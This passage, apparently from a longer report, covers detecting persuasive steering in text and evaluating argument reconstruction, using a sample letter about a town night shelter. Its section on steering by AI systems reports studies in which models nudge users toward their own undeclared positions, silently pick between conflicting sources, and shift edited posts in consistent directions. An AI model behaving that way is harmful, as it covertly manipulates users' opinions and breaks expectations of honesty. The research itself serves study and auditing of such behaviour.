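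Readers can ask for evidence of an implied claim, such as that the shelter closed the shops, but steering adds no claim for them to check. One way to detect it is to rewrite a passage, keeping every stated and implied claim, and see whether it becomes less persuasive. For example, "When will it stop putting people from elsewhere before families?" makes much the same accusation as the original in a milder tone. The test is rough because a loaded word often carries a claim as well. "Outsiders" suggests that the people in the shelter don't come from the town, which birth certificates could probably disprove for some of them. A reading aid should therefore report the word both as the source of an implied premise and as loaded wording.

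Omitted facts are easy to confuse with missing premises. The claim that the shelter caused the closures is a missing premise in the letter, and supplying it makes the argument stronger. The letter also omits how many shops close on Mill Street in an ordinary year. Adding that fact may weaken the argument, since three closures would mean little on a street that loses three shops most years.

### The main kinds of steering

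Loaded wording is the easiest kind of steering to point to, because the words are on the page and a plainer substitute usually exists. The letter could have said "homeless people", for example, while a charity's leaflet might say "guests".

Framing means choosing an angle on a subject. The letter treats the shelter as a matter of trade and of fairness to local people. A nurse writing about the same shelter might treat it as a matter of health and mention frostbite instead of shops, and both letters could be accurate in every sentence. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that labels articles with any of nine frames, such as health and safety, or crime and punishment.

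Selective facts are true statements that readers would interpret differently if they knew certain other facts. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public messages, gives the example of a post comparing poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The figures were accurate, but the post encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it. It left out the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure.

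Reversing the Mill Street letter shows the effect of order: "When will the council stop putting outsiders before families? It will not say who approved the night shelter. Since that opened in March, three shops on Mill Street have closed." Readers now see the accusation first and can judge whether the facts that follow support it. In the original, they read the facts first, so the accusation may feel like something they had already begun to think.

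A rhetorical question makes an assertion in a form that doesn't seem to need support. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, studied whether language models distinguish such questions from requests for information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on questions from Twitter and Reddit. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random rhetorical question above a random ordinary one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best probes scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on the site they were trained on, and probes tested on the other site scored about 0.7 to 0.8. However, probes from the two sites often disagreed about which questions were the most rhetorical. Some responded to a stance that builds up over a long argument, and others to the form of the question. "When will it stop?"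 has the form of an ordinary request for a date, so a model that relied on form might not recognize it as rhetorical.

An emotional appeal invites readers to feel something about the subject. The word "families" in the letter does this by bringing to mind homes and children, which the closures may not have affected.

Evasion means avoiding a question while seeming to respond to it. Suppose a reporter asks who approved the shelter and a councillor says, "We followed every procedure, and we're proud of the support we offer." The reply names nobody, though a reader in a hurry may not notice. The letter's "will not say" describes an outright refusal, and only the council's own words would show whether it refused or evaded.

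### Apt emotion and untraceable omissions

Suppose another resident writes, "Two men froze to death in doorways on Mill Street last winter. Where should the others sleep?" The first sentence will upset many readers, but it also gives them a reason to want a shelter, so the feeling isn't steering. If the writer went on to describe the bodies, that would add distress without strengthening the case. Identifying steering this way means deciding how much feeling the facts justify, which brings a model close to judging the argument. A reading aid can instead report which words invite which feeling, and whether those words also state a reason.

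Strong emotion is a poor sign of misleading text. In Yi's collection, 58.3% of the misleading messages were highly emotional, compared with 12.7% of the others, but the overall association was weak (0.157, where 1 is the strongest possible). The collection comes from fact-checks and contains only 63 messages that did not mislead, so it can't show how emotional honest public writing usually is.

Omissions are even harder to identify. A careful reader can notice that the rate of closures is missing, because a count that starts in March raises the question of how many shops closed earlier. But if one of the three shopkeepers retired and another moved to bigger premises, nothing in the letter would show that those facts were left out. A model could list possible explanations that the letter doesn't mention, but every text leaves out nearly everything, so the list could be very long without telling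 readers anything about Mill Street. Identifying the omission that matters requires evidence from outside the letter. Without that evidence, a reading aid can still accurately report that the letter considers no other cause, whatever happened to the shops.

### Catalogues of persuasion techniques

Researchers who want machines to detect steering usually start from a fixed list of techniques. The most widely used list had 18 techniques in 2019, for English news articles, and grew to 23 in six groups by 2023. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 25 in the same six groups. The last column of the table below suggests where the Mill Street letter might fit.

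| Group | What the text does | Techniques | In the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or body instead of the topic | Name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | "will not say who approved it" |
| Justification | Backs a statement with an explanation or appeal | Appeals to patriotism, authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice | "outsiders before families" |
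| Simplification | Oversimplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence | The step from the shelter to the closures |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity | None |
| Call | Urges readers to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killers, appeals to time | None |
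| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition | "outsiders" |

The list has no label for omission, order or rhetorical questions, so even a perfect detector of all 25 techniques would not detect that the rate of closures is missing. Some labels also contain an opinion about the facts. "Causal oversimplification", for example, implies that the real causes were more complicated.

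Piskorski and colleagues applied the list to 222 documents, which were Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. Their annotators marked 7,412 instances of the techniques, most often loaded language. Between 46% and 59% of sentences, depending on the language, contained at least one technique. A reading aid that highlighted everything on the list would mark about half of a parliamentary debate, and readers would soon learn to ignore the highlighting.

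The annotators had most trouble with techniques that require a reader to remember earlier text or know what is missing, such as straw men, red herrings and oversimplified causes. Annotators often disagree in this kind of labeling. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), an earlier detection contest, reports an average agreement of 0.6 between individual annotators and the final labels. In its pilot, many passages were marked by only one annotator. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) treats moderate agreement as typical of such labels because they depend on interpretation.

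### How well machines detect steering

The browser assistant that Milner and colleagues describe is part of an extension with more than 140,000 users. It highlights sentences that contain any of the 23 techniques, and a slider lets the user hide less certain detections. Across nine languages, three of them absent from its training data, the detector averages a macro F1 of 23.7 and a micro F1 of 41.8 out of 100. Macro F1 weights every technique equally, whereas micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques such as loaded language dominate it. The gap suggests that the detector does much worse on rare techniques. The macro F1 for identifying frames is higher, at 59.9. These classifiers come from research published in 2023 and 2024, so their scores indicate how well a tool that journalists use now performs, not what the best current language models could do.

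Language models detect subtle persuasion less reliably than open persuasion. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite persuasive texts written by people, then asked four models from 2024 and 2025 whether each text was persuasive. The four models' F1 barely changed when the texts had only been paraphrased. It rose by 5.33% on average when the rewriting model had tried to strengthen the persuasion, and fell by 20.42% when it had tried to make the persuasion subtler. Human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of the new texts to be persuasive. But nobody measured how well the texts persuaded readers, so the subtler versions may have been harder to detect partly because they were weaker.

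Some systems use the techniques to judge a text. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the six groups with labels for emotions and for the roles a text gives to people, such as aggressor or sufferer. Its system uses these and the text itself to classify whether the text is disinformation, with a macro F1 of 0.85 across five datasets. A reading aid would show the labels without the classification.

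The best evidence on evasion comes from CLARITY, a contest that Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. They cite earlier research in which politicians gave explicit answers to only 39–46% of questions in television interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people. Systems in the contest read questions put to four US presidents and classified each answer as a clear reply, an ambivalent reply or a clear non-reply. A second task split the answers into nine categories. Clear non-replies include declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification, and ambivalent replies include hinting, generalising, answering in part, dodging and deflecting.

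The best system had a macro F1 of 0.89 on the three broad categories and 0.68 on the nine narrow ones, compared with 0.61 on the narrow ones for the next best system. The scoring was generous, since a label counted as correct if any annotator had chosen it. The annotators could easily tell clear replies from clear non-replies (a kappa of 0.97) but often disagreed about whether an answer was general or implicit (0.43). A model could therefore report fairly safely that the councillor's reply about procedures doesn't name anyone, but it would be less safe to call the reply a dodge or a deflection. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating any of these labels as evidence about a speaker's honesty.

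### Recovering the impression and the mechanism

Yi's study is close to the reading aid's task because it examines both what readers are likely to conclude from a message and how the message leads them there. It covers 2,216 fact-checked messages from 2019 to 2025. Where Yi's team identified a misleading mechanism, unsupported inference (24.8% of cases), exaggeration (22.8%) and omission or selective presentation (17.6%) were each more common than fabrication or alteration (16%).

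Five language models then received each claim with a short description of its context, but not the fact-check. Depending on the model, 84% to 97% of their statements of the likely interpretation fully matched the reference version. They were far worse at naming the mechanism, with macro F1 scores from 0.17 to 0.52, and none scored above 0.46 on omission.

The design of the test accounts for some of this gap. The models were given a description of the context, which could reveal the interpretation. In one example, a governor posted that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion, and the description said that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies. The mechanism labels relied on evidence that the models were not given, and a claim alone does not show which relevant fact is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models, had also drafted the reference labels, which people then checked.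 That should have given it an advantage, but Claude Fable 5 scored higher on both interpretation and mechanism.

The models also did badly on the few messages that misled nobody, with F1 scores from 0.03 to 0.39. A reading aid built to look for steering may well report it in a harmless letter. On this evidence, a model could probably report that readers of the Mill Street letter will blame the shelter, but would be much less reliable at identifying how the letter leads them to.

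### Steering by AI systems

Language models can steer people too, when they give advice, answer questions from documents or edit a draft. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. The questions concerned public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI, and each had two opposing answers. The researchers made each model choose between the answers and treated its choice as its own position, without supposing that it held a belief. In fresh conversations they then asked for help in three ways:

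- Advocacy: the user wants the strongest argument for a given side.
- Hypothetical: the user has to answer the question in general, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user faces the decision in real life, leans towards one side and wants the same help.

Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards that side, and s₂ the score when the user leans against it:

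own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2

A model that always backs the user gets 0 for own influence and 4 for ask influence, while one that always backs its own side gets 4 for own influence and 0 for ask influence. Claude Sonnet 5 chose "acceptable" when asked whether people may ask a friend how much rent they pay. One of its replies to a user who agreed scored 1.5, and one to a user who disagreed scored 2.0. Own influence is therefore 1.75 and ask influence is −0.25, which means it pushed both users towards "acceptable" and pushed the one who disagreed slightly more.

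In the advocacy conversations, all six models argued whichever side the user requested, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They differed sharply once users wanted help with their thinking. These are the results for hypothetical questions about public policy:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
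| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced what the user already thought, while Grok often steered users towards its own position. Sonnet and Muse have similar results in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Across the models, steering towards their own position was strongest on moral questions and weakest on policy questions.

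The models seldom mentioned any of this in their replies. In 85% of the hypothetical replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position, the model never stated a view as its own. Sonnet stated a view as its own in 42% of such replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. The models also criticised users one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's own side, and in 16% when the user leaned the same way.

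"Covert" is too strong for some of these replies. Grok often opened with a flat "No", which made its disagreement clear even if it didn't present the answer as an opinion. Users had also asked for help thinking, and criticism can help. On some questions, one side is better supported. For example, a passenger gains no time by standing up while the plane is still taxiing. A model might criticise one side and choose the other because the first is weak.

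Measurements inside the three open models give stronger evidence that the position itself affects the advice. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a probe of its internal activity predicted which side it would choose with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed that activity in the opposite direction, Qwen's average score on hypothetical questions fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's moved much less. The same push hardly affected advocacy, and a random push of equal size did not reverse the replies. At full strength, the original push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but at half strength it moved them the same way and left 96% intact. The study used one English wording for each type of request, and no humans checked the scores.

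Models can also answer from one of two conflicting sources without mentioning the conflict. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the first Pokémon game. Even when the prompt told it to describe any conflict before answering, it mentioned one in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. Assefa and Cho could change which document it answered from by altering its internal activity. Making it mention the conflict required a different alteration, which worked in at most 46 of 109 cases where the prompt had failed.

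The sides here are documents rather than opinions, and larger models may do better. Still, a reading aid often has to choose between readings. The Mill Street letter could mean that the council was wrong to open the shelter or that the shelter should close, and a model may not mention both even when told to.

The third kind of evidence concerns editing, which is closer to what a reading aid does. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They scored each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Most models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis measures shifts in how strongly a post takes its side. It excludes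 rewrites that changed sides, since users would probably reject them, but including them gave similar results.

A model's stated opinions only partly predicted the direction of its edits (a correlation of 0.41). The models expressed positive opinions of atheism, for example, but made posts about it more negative. The scores come from classifiers, which might rate polished writing as more strongly opinionated, but the scores shifted as expected when the researchers gave the models a political viewpoint to adopt. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also found that models change the meaning of a text more than human editors do, even when the models are prompted to correct only the grammar.

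Small shifts may grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which each person's opinion mixes their original view, with weight λ, and the views they see in other people's edited posts. In the simplest version, editing pulls every opinion towards a fixed point and keeps a fraction k of its distance from that point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the lasting shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

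(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − k)).

With λ = 0.3 and k = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with edits like Gemma's, it reached 8.9. Nobody has observed this effect among real users.

Platforms can also slant a model's output through the instructions they give it. The same researchers reproduced "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok adds context, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's notes supported pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. The difference came largely from one line in X's instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

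### What a single text can show

A reading aid normally has one text to work on, and much of this steering doesn't show in one text:

| Effect | What one output shows | What a reader would need to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that favours the model's side | One-sided criticism, if there is any | Replies to users who lean each way |
| An undeclared position | Only that the reply declares none | The model's answer when forced to choose |
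| A silent choice between sources | One answer, stated as fact | Both source documents |
| A shift in an edited post | Nothing, unless the reader has the draft | The draft, and many other drafts to show a pattern |
| Slanted notes on posts | Whether one note supports its post | Notes on posts from both sides |

Auditors can make such comparisons even when they can't look inside a model. *Propaganda AI* describes a method that asks several models many versions of a question and flags a model whose answers are both unusually uniform and unlike the others'.

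Reading aids need the same kind of check, because they are also instructed to restate people's words without changing the meaning. If a model makes posts on some topics a little stronger, it may do the same to the conclusions it reports. A developer could give the model matched letters for and against the Mill Street shelter and compare how strongly it words their conclusions. A reader with only one letter and its reconstruction couldn't see the difference.

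## What makes a reconstruction faithful, and how to measure it

Anyone checking whether a model has changed a letter's meaning first has to decide which meaning counts. It could be what the writer meant, what the words support, or what readers take from them.

### The writer, the text and the reader

Suppose the writer of the Mill Street letter had some specific complaints in mind, and one of its readers has a suspicious nature:

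| Words in the letter | What the writer meant | What the letter supports | What this reader took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since the night shelter opened" | The shelter's vans took the customers' parking spaces. | The shelter had something to do with the closures. | People from the shelter robbed the shops. |
| "will not say who approved it" | The council leader did a friend a favour. | The council has something to hide. | Somebody took a bribe. |
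| "outsiders" | People from the next town | The people who use the shelter | Immigrants |

A writer can mean something and fail to convey it. In *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, Saul (2002) imagines writing a reference for Fred, a poor philosopher and petty thief who types well. She writes only that he is a good typist, expecting a philosophy department to infer the rest. But Fred has applied for a job as a typist. The reference tells the employers what they wanted to know, so they have no reason to look for a further message, and on Grice's account it implicates none. Saul concludes that speakers can't implicate whatever they like, because implicating something requires making it available to the audience. The Mill Street writer has not met this condition for the message about the parking spaces.

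A newspaper reader has only the text of a letter to interpret, so a reading aid should report what that text supports. Reporting whatever a reader infers would also be unfair to the writer, who would be blamed for that reader's ideas about immigrants.

This target still depends on the audience. A philosophy department would have understood the message in Fred's reference. A Mill Street resident who knows that all three shops stood next to the shelter has more reason to infer a cause than someone who doesn't. A developer therefore has to specify a reader, perhaps someone who knows the language and ordinary facts of town life, has no inside knowledge, and assumes the writer is trying to be relevant.

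A drawback of faithful reconstruction is that it omits inferences the text doesn't support, even when they influence readers. The case for the reading aid starts from the claim that unstated content moves people, and unsupported inferences move them too. If half the town finished the letter believing that the shelter's users had robbed the shops, a faithful reconstruction would leave out the belief that mattered most. A developer with survey evidence could report that belief separately, as something many readers infer, without attributing it to the letter.

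### Why a valid argument can be unfaithful

Philosophers who reconstruct arguments usually want the result to be a good argument as well as an accurate one. Burke separates two tasks, finding the argument the author intended and building the strongest one. Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe a spectrum between them. A reconstruction is accurate if the analyst can defend it by pointing to the wording and context of the text. Accuracy often conflicts with charity, because every added premise makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, even when it helps the argument.

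Here is a reconstruction of the Mill Street letter that has given up accuracy altogether:

1. The people who use night shelters are criminals.
2. Anything that brings criminals to a shopping street should close.
3. The night shelter brings its users to Mill Street, which is a shopping street.
4. So the night shelter should close.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion depends on every premise. But nothing in the letter supports the first premise, and the reconstruction omits the shops that closed.

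Conversely, a faithful reconstruction of a bad argument may well be invalid. Brun and Betz advise analysts not to supply a premise that the arguer would reject as too strong, even if nothing weaker would complete the argument. In that case, they would call the argument weak. A reading aid can't call it weak without judging it, but it can report that the letter gives no reason to think that closing the shelter would help the remaining shops.

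An accurate premise can still be attributed to the wrong person. Brun and Betz discuss the economist John Harsanyi's attack on the maximin principle, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi imagines a choice between a tedious job in New York and a good one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, following the principle means taking the tedious job, which Harsanyi considers absurd. His argument has an unstated premise that a poor job is much better than dying in a plane crash. This premise has to be acceptable to John Rawls, who defended the principle, because the argument starts from his position. Similarly, if a supporter of the shelter had written the Mill Street letter as a parody, the premises would belong to the people it mocked.

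Brun and Betz also delete rhetorical embellishment from their reconstructions. A reading aid has to report this embellishment, so even a perfect reconstruction of the argument would be only part of a faithful output.

### What a logic check can measure

Validity is attractive as a measure because a program can test it. In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a 770-million-parameter language model to turn short texts into explicit arguments and then into logical formulae, which they passed to a theorem prover. They also checked automatically for duplicate statements, statements not used in any step, and premises that merely repeat the conclusion. They scored faithfulness separately, checking, for instance, whether the reasons the model quoted appeared word for word in the source, and whether it treated the conclusion as unstated only when the source had left it out.

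About 72% of the model's reconstructions were valid. Among those whose conclusion differed from the intended one, 68% were still valid, so the prover's validity check was almost useless for detecting a changed conclusion. Some of these conclusions may have been acceptable alternatives, since Betz and Richardson measured the difference by word overlap, and they think many texts have several legitimate reconstructions. When they generated reconstructions in 16 different ways, virtually every text yielded at least one valid argument. A developer who kept only the valid ones could therefore nearly always show the reader a reconstruction.

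The training makes this worse, because Betz and Richardson taught the model to turn any text into a valid argument, even when the original was fallacious. They did find that the source argument was more likely to be invalid when reconstructions produced in different ways disagreed. Simple classifiers built on signs like this were right about 10% more often than chance.

A logic check catches reconstructions that are presented as complete but aren't. It is useful for the part of the output that lists what an argument requires, such as the premise that closing the shelter would do some good, but it can't establish that the letter conveys that premise. The model itself translated the arguments into formulae, and any mistakes in that translation affect the check. The prover accepted 92.7% of a set of arguments that were valid by construction.

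### Comparing the output with an expert's

A program can also compare a reconstruction with one written by an expert. Suppose the expert wrote "The shelter drove out the shops." A program that counts shared words would give "The shelter never drove out the shops" six out of six, because it contains all the expert's words, and "Traders went under because of the hostel" one out of six, because it shares only "the".

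BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of words, so it gives credit for synonyms, but it barely separates strong models from weak ones. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, the 11 models' average BERTScores on the writing tasks all fell between 0.79 and 0.87, while their F1 scores for finding the parts of an argument ranged from 0.31 to 0.60. Human ratings also differed more than BERTScores did. People rated one Mistral model's counterarguments 3.49 out of 5 for argumentativeness when it had been trained on that task and 2.68 when it had been trained only on others, while the BERTScores were 0.825 and 0.791. Ajjour and colleagues accept that evaluating written arguments reliably would require human judgement.

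Comparing claims instead of words solves part of the problem. Suppose experts list 120 items for a set of letters. A model reports 150, and 90 of them match an item on the list:

- Precision = 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60
- Recall = 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

These figures count the other 60 reports as false alarms, but the experts may simply have missed some of them. If reviewers reread the letters and accept 30 of the 60, the list grows to 150 items and the matches to 120. Precision, recall and F1 all become 0.80, although the model's output hasn't changed. The result also depends on what counts as a match. "The shelter drove the shops out" is a stronger claim than "the shelter had something to do with the closures", so a strict reviewer would reject it as a match.

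The formulas also weight every item equally. A model that misses the letter's main conclusion loses no more recall than one that misses the premise that the shelter stands near Mill Street. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the items by importance, but then they have to agree on the weights.

### Asking people

Human raters can recognise a good reconstruction even when its wording is unfamiliar. They can also give separate grades for what the model left out, what it added and how strongly it worded each claim. Separate grades are useful because an output can be complete but exaggerated, and a single grade would hide that.

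The question raters are asked also affects which errors they find. In *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations*, Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) had a language model write propositions that people might infer from a text, then asked human judges whether the propositions were plausible. Judges who see only the model's propositions can catch a bad one, but nothing prompts them to look for omissions. To find those, raters should write down what the text conveys before they see the model's output.

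Pastor and Oostdijk found more genuine disagreement when their annotators built an interpretation from scratch than when they could rely on possible outside sources. Their experiments suggest that a model can learn from the spread of answers, which a majority vote discards. If seven of ten raters read the Mill Street letter as a call to close the shelter and three read it as only blaming the council, a faithful output might give both readings.

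Surveys put the question to ordinary readers instead of trained raters. They are the only direct measure of what readers take from a text, and they would expose a reconstruction that no reader recognises, such as the trivial premise that if the stated facts hold, the shelter should close. They can also create the belief they are meant to measure. Someone who read nothing into the word "since" may say yes when an interviewer asks whether the letter blames the shelter. It helps to ask an open question first, such as what the writer is getting at, and then offer a list of claims that includes some the letter plainly doesn't make. If many people accept those too, their answers about the shelter are poor evidence of what they took from the letter.

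Readers may not agree on what a text implies. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), 51 people sorted 30 prompts into three classes according to what each implied. Pairs of people chose the same class 61% of the time (a kappa of 0.414). Everyone agreed on the clearest prompt, but only 43% chose the most common answer for the least clear one. The researchers had written the prompts to fit the three classes, so readers would probably disagree more about a letter from a real newspaper.

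### Deleting a conclusion and asking for it back

Researchers can avoid paying experts by deleting a text's stated conclusion and asking a model to restore it. Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021) collected 136,996 texts with their conclusions for *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts*. Many came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum's rules require each post's title to sum up the author's view, so the title can serve as the missing conclusion.

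This measure comes closest to what the writer meant, because the answer is in the writer's own words. But the remaining text does not always support that answer. In a sample of 200 posts, Syed and colleagues found the conclusion word for word in 12.8% and in paraphrase in another 24.1%. Readers had to infer it in 57.8% of the posts and couldn't derive it in 5.3%. Several conclusions may also fit the same text. A passage explaining how caffeine releases fat and adrenaline could support "caffeine is good" or "caffeine improves physical performance", and a model that gives one when the writer gave the other hasn't misread the text.

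Deleted premises raise the same difficulty. In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Düsterhus and colleagues (2023) removed sentences from essays by learners of English. They chose sentences that seemed central to the essay and important to its quality, and whose removal left no obvious break in the text. One was "Smoking is not healthy to anyone", from a paragraph on banning smoking in restaurants. Annotators compared 200 of the shortened arguments with the originals and found that 61% had become less sufficient, meaning that the premises gave less reason to accept the conclusion or that the conclusion was less clear. 29% were as sufficient as before, and 10% were more so. Deleting argumentative sentences at random made 53.5% of arguments less sufficient, so careful selection helped only somewhat. The annotators' agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

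In at least a third of the cases, then, the argument apparently did not need the deleted sentence, and a model that fails to restore it may still understand the argument. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their gaps may not be enthymemes in the traditional sense. A writer who leaves out a premise on purpose usually makes sure readers can supply it, as the Mill Street writer does with "since" and "stop". The learners never meant to leave out the sentence about smoking, so they had no reason to make sure readers could supply it.

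### Edits that should change the output

A more direct test is to change the letter and see whether the output changes with it. For the Mill Street letter, a tester could make these edits one at a time:

| Change to the letter | What should happen to the output |
|---|---|
| "Since the night shelter opened in March" becomes "This year". | The claim that the shelter caused the closures disappears. |
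| "Will not say who approved it" becomes "has not been asked who approved it". | The hint that the council has something to hide disappears. |
| The closing question goes. | The charge of favouritism disappears, and the causal claim stays. |
| "Mill Street" becomes "Church Street". | Only the name changes. |

If the model still blames the shelter after the first edit, it is drawing on something other than the letter, perhaps on similar letters in its training data. A wrong output after the last edit would be just as worrying, because the street name doesn't affect the argument.

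The first edit leaves "it" in the second sentence with nothing to refer to. Changing that sentence to say "who approved the night shelter" puts the shelter back beside the closures, and readers may connect them again. Replacing "it" with "the new parking charges" is better, since the model should then report that the letter blames the charges. Edits also test only whether the output depends on the right words, so a model that described every "since" as an accusation would pass the first test despite being wrong about most letters.

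Researchers learned to value this kind of test after an episode with a 2018 benchmark. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) tested whether computers could identify the unstated premise, or warrant, that connects a reason to a claim. The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. Crowd workers first wrote a premise that would turn the same reason against the claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim, in this case to "most house cats face enemies". The benchmark had 1,970 items, each with a reason, a claim and two warrants to choose between. People averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged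 90.9%. The best of the first computer systems scored 56%, when guessing would give 50%.

Within months, BERT, a language model from Google, reached 77% in its best run. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that it was using clues in the wording. The word "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and choosing that warrant gave the right answer 61% of the time. Other common words were also clues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reasons and claims, it still reached 71%, although there was no longer any argument to understand. Clues in the reasons and claims could account for the remaining six points.

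Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each warrant was now correct in one version and wrong in the other, so words like "not" no longer helped predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments.

Current models do much better on the original items. One model in Ajjour and colleagues' tests scored 0.91, about level with trained people. Its prompt contained only four examples of the task, so it had less opportunity than BERT to learn patterns specific to the benchmark, though its training data may have included the items. The mirrored version would better show how much of that score comes from understanding. Even then, a reading aid has to write a premise, which is harder than picking the better of two.

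### Swapping the political side

Matched letters can show whether a model treats one side more harshly. A counterpart to the Mill Street letter might read:

> Since the night shelter closed in March, three people have died on Mill Street. The council will not say who approved it. When will it stop putting shopkeepers before the homeless?

The model should report that both letters make a causal claim, hint at impropriety and allege favouritism, and it should use equally strong words for each letter. If it writes that one letter "insinuates" and the other "raises concerns", its wording favours the second.

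The two letters are not perfect mirror images, because many people would find it more plausible that closing a shelter leads to deaths than that opening one ruins shops. This could affect how strongly readers infer the cause. Testers can reduce the problem by using many pairs on different topics. They can also change only a letter's signature, from a councillor of one party to one of another. The output should then be the same apart from the party's name, unless the signature changes what a phrase such as "outsiders" refers to.

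A model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. It would pass a test of equal treatment if it invented a racist premise for every letter, whichever side the letter took, or if it reported nothing.

### False alarms on neutral text

Most tests use texts chosen for being persuasive. But readers who leave a reading aid switched on will also show it bus timetables and notices such as "The Mill Street night shelter opens at 8 p.m. and has 20 beds." A model that tends to find attempts to steer the reader may report that "has 20 beds" hints at overcrowding.

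Even a low rate of such errors can spoil the output when steering is rare. Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 passages, of which 100 steer. The model detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 10% of 900 = 90

If 100 passages in 1,000 steer the reader, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the passages that steer and 90% of those that don't will be wrong in half of its flags. If only 10 in 1,000 steer, it will produce 9 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so 92% of its flags will be wrong. In a parliamentary debate where half the passages steer, only 10% of its flags will be wrong.

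Precision measured on a collection of propaganda is therefore weak evidence of precision on the local news. Developers should test on a mixture that resembles what their users read, and report the false-alarm rate on neutral text separately. Deciding which texts are neutral is difficult when the case is less clear than the timetable, as with a council press release. A model that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the detection rate.

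### Models as judges

Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model as a judge, which can recognise paraphrases and score thousands of reconstructions overnight. Ajjour and colleagues decided against a judge model, partly because such models soon go out of date and partly because their benchmark was meant to compare them with one another. When the model under test is a reading aid, the judge may also share its mistakes. If both wrongly take "outsiders" to mean immigrants, the judge will mark the error as correct.

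*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, October 2026) tests how reliably a model checks argument graphs, which are diagrams of a text's statements with links showing which support or attack which. Bąba and Chudziak took 112 existing graphs that people had drawn of short texts, and damaged each copy in one of four ways: removing a required entry, giving two elements the same identifier, pointing a link at something that didn't exist, or making statements support one another in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed each of the 404 damaged graphs and the 112 originals three times.

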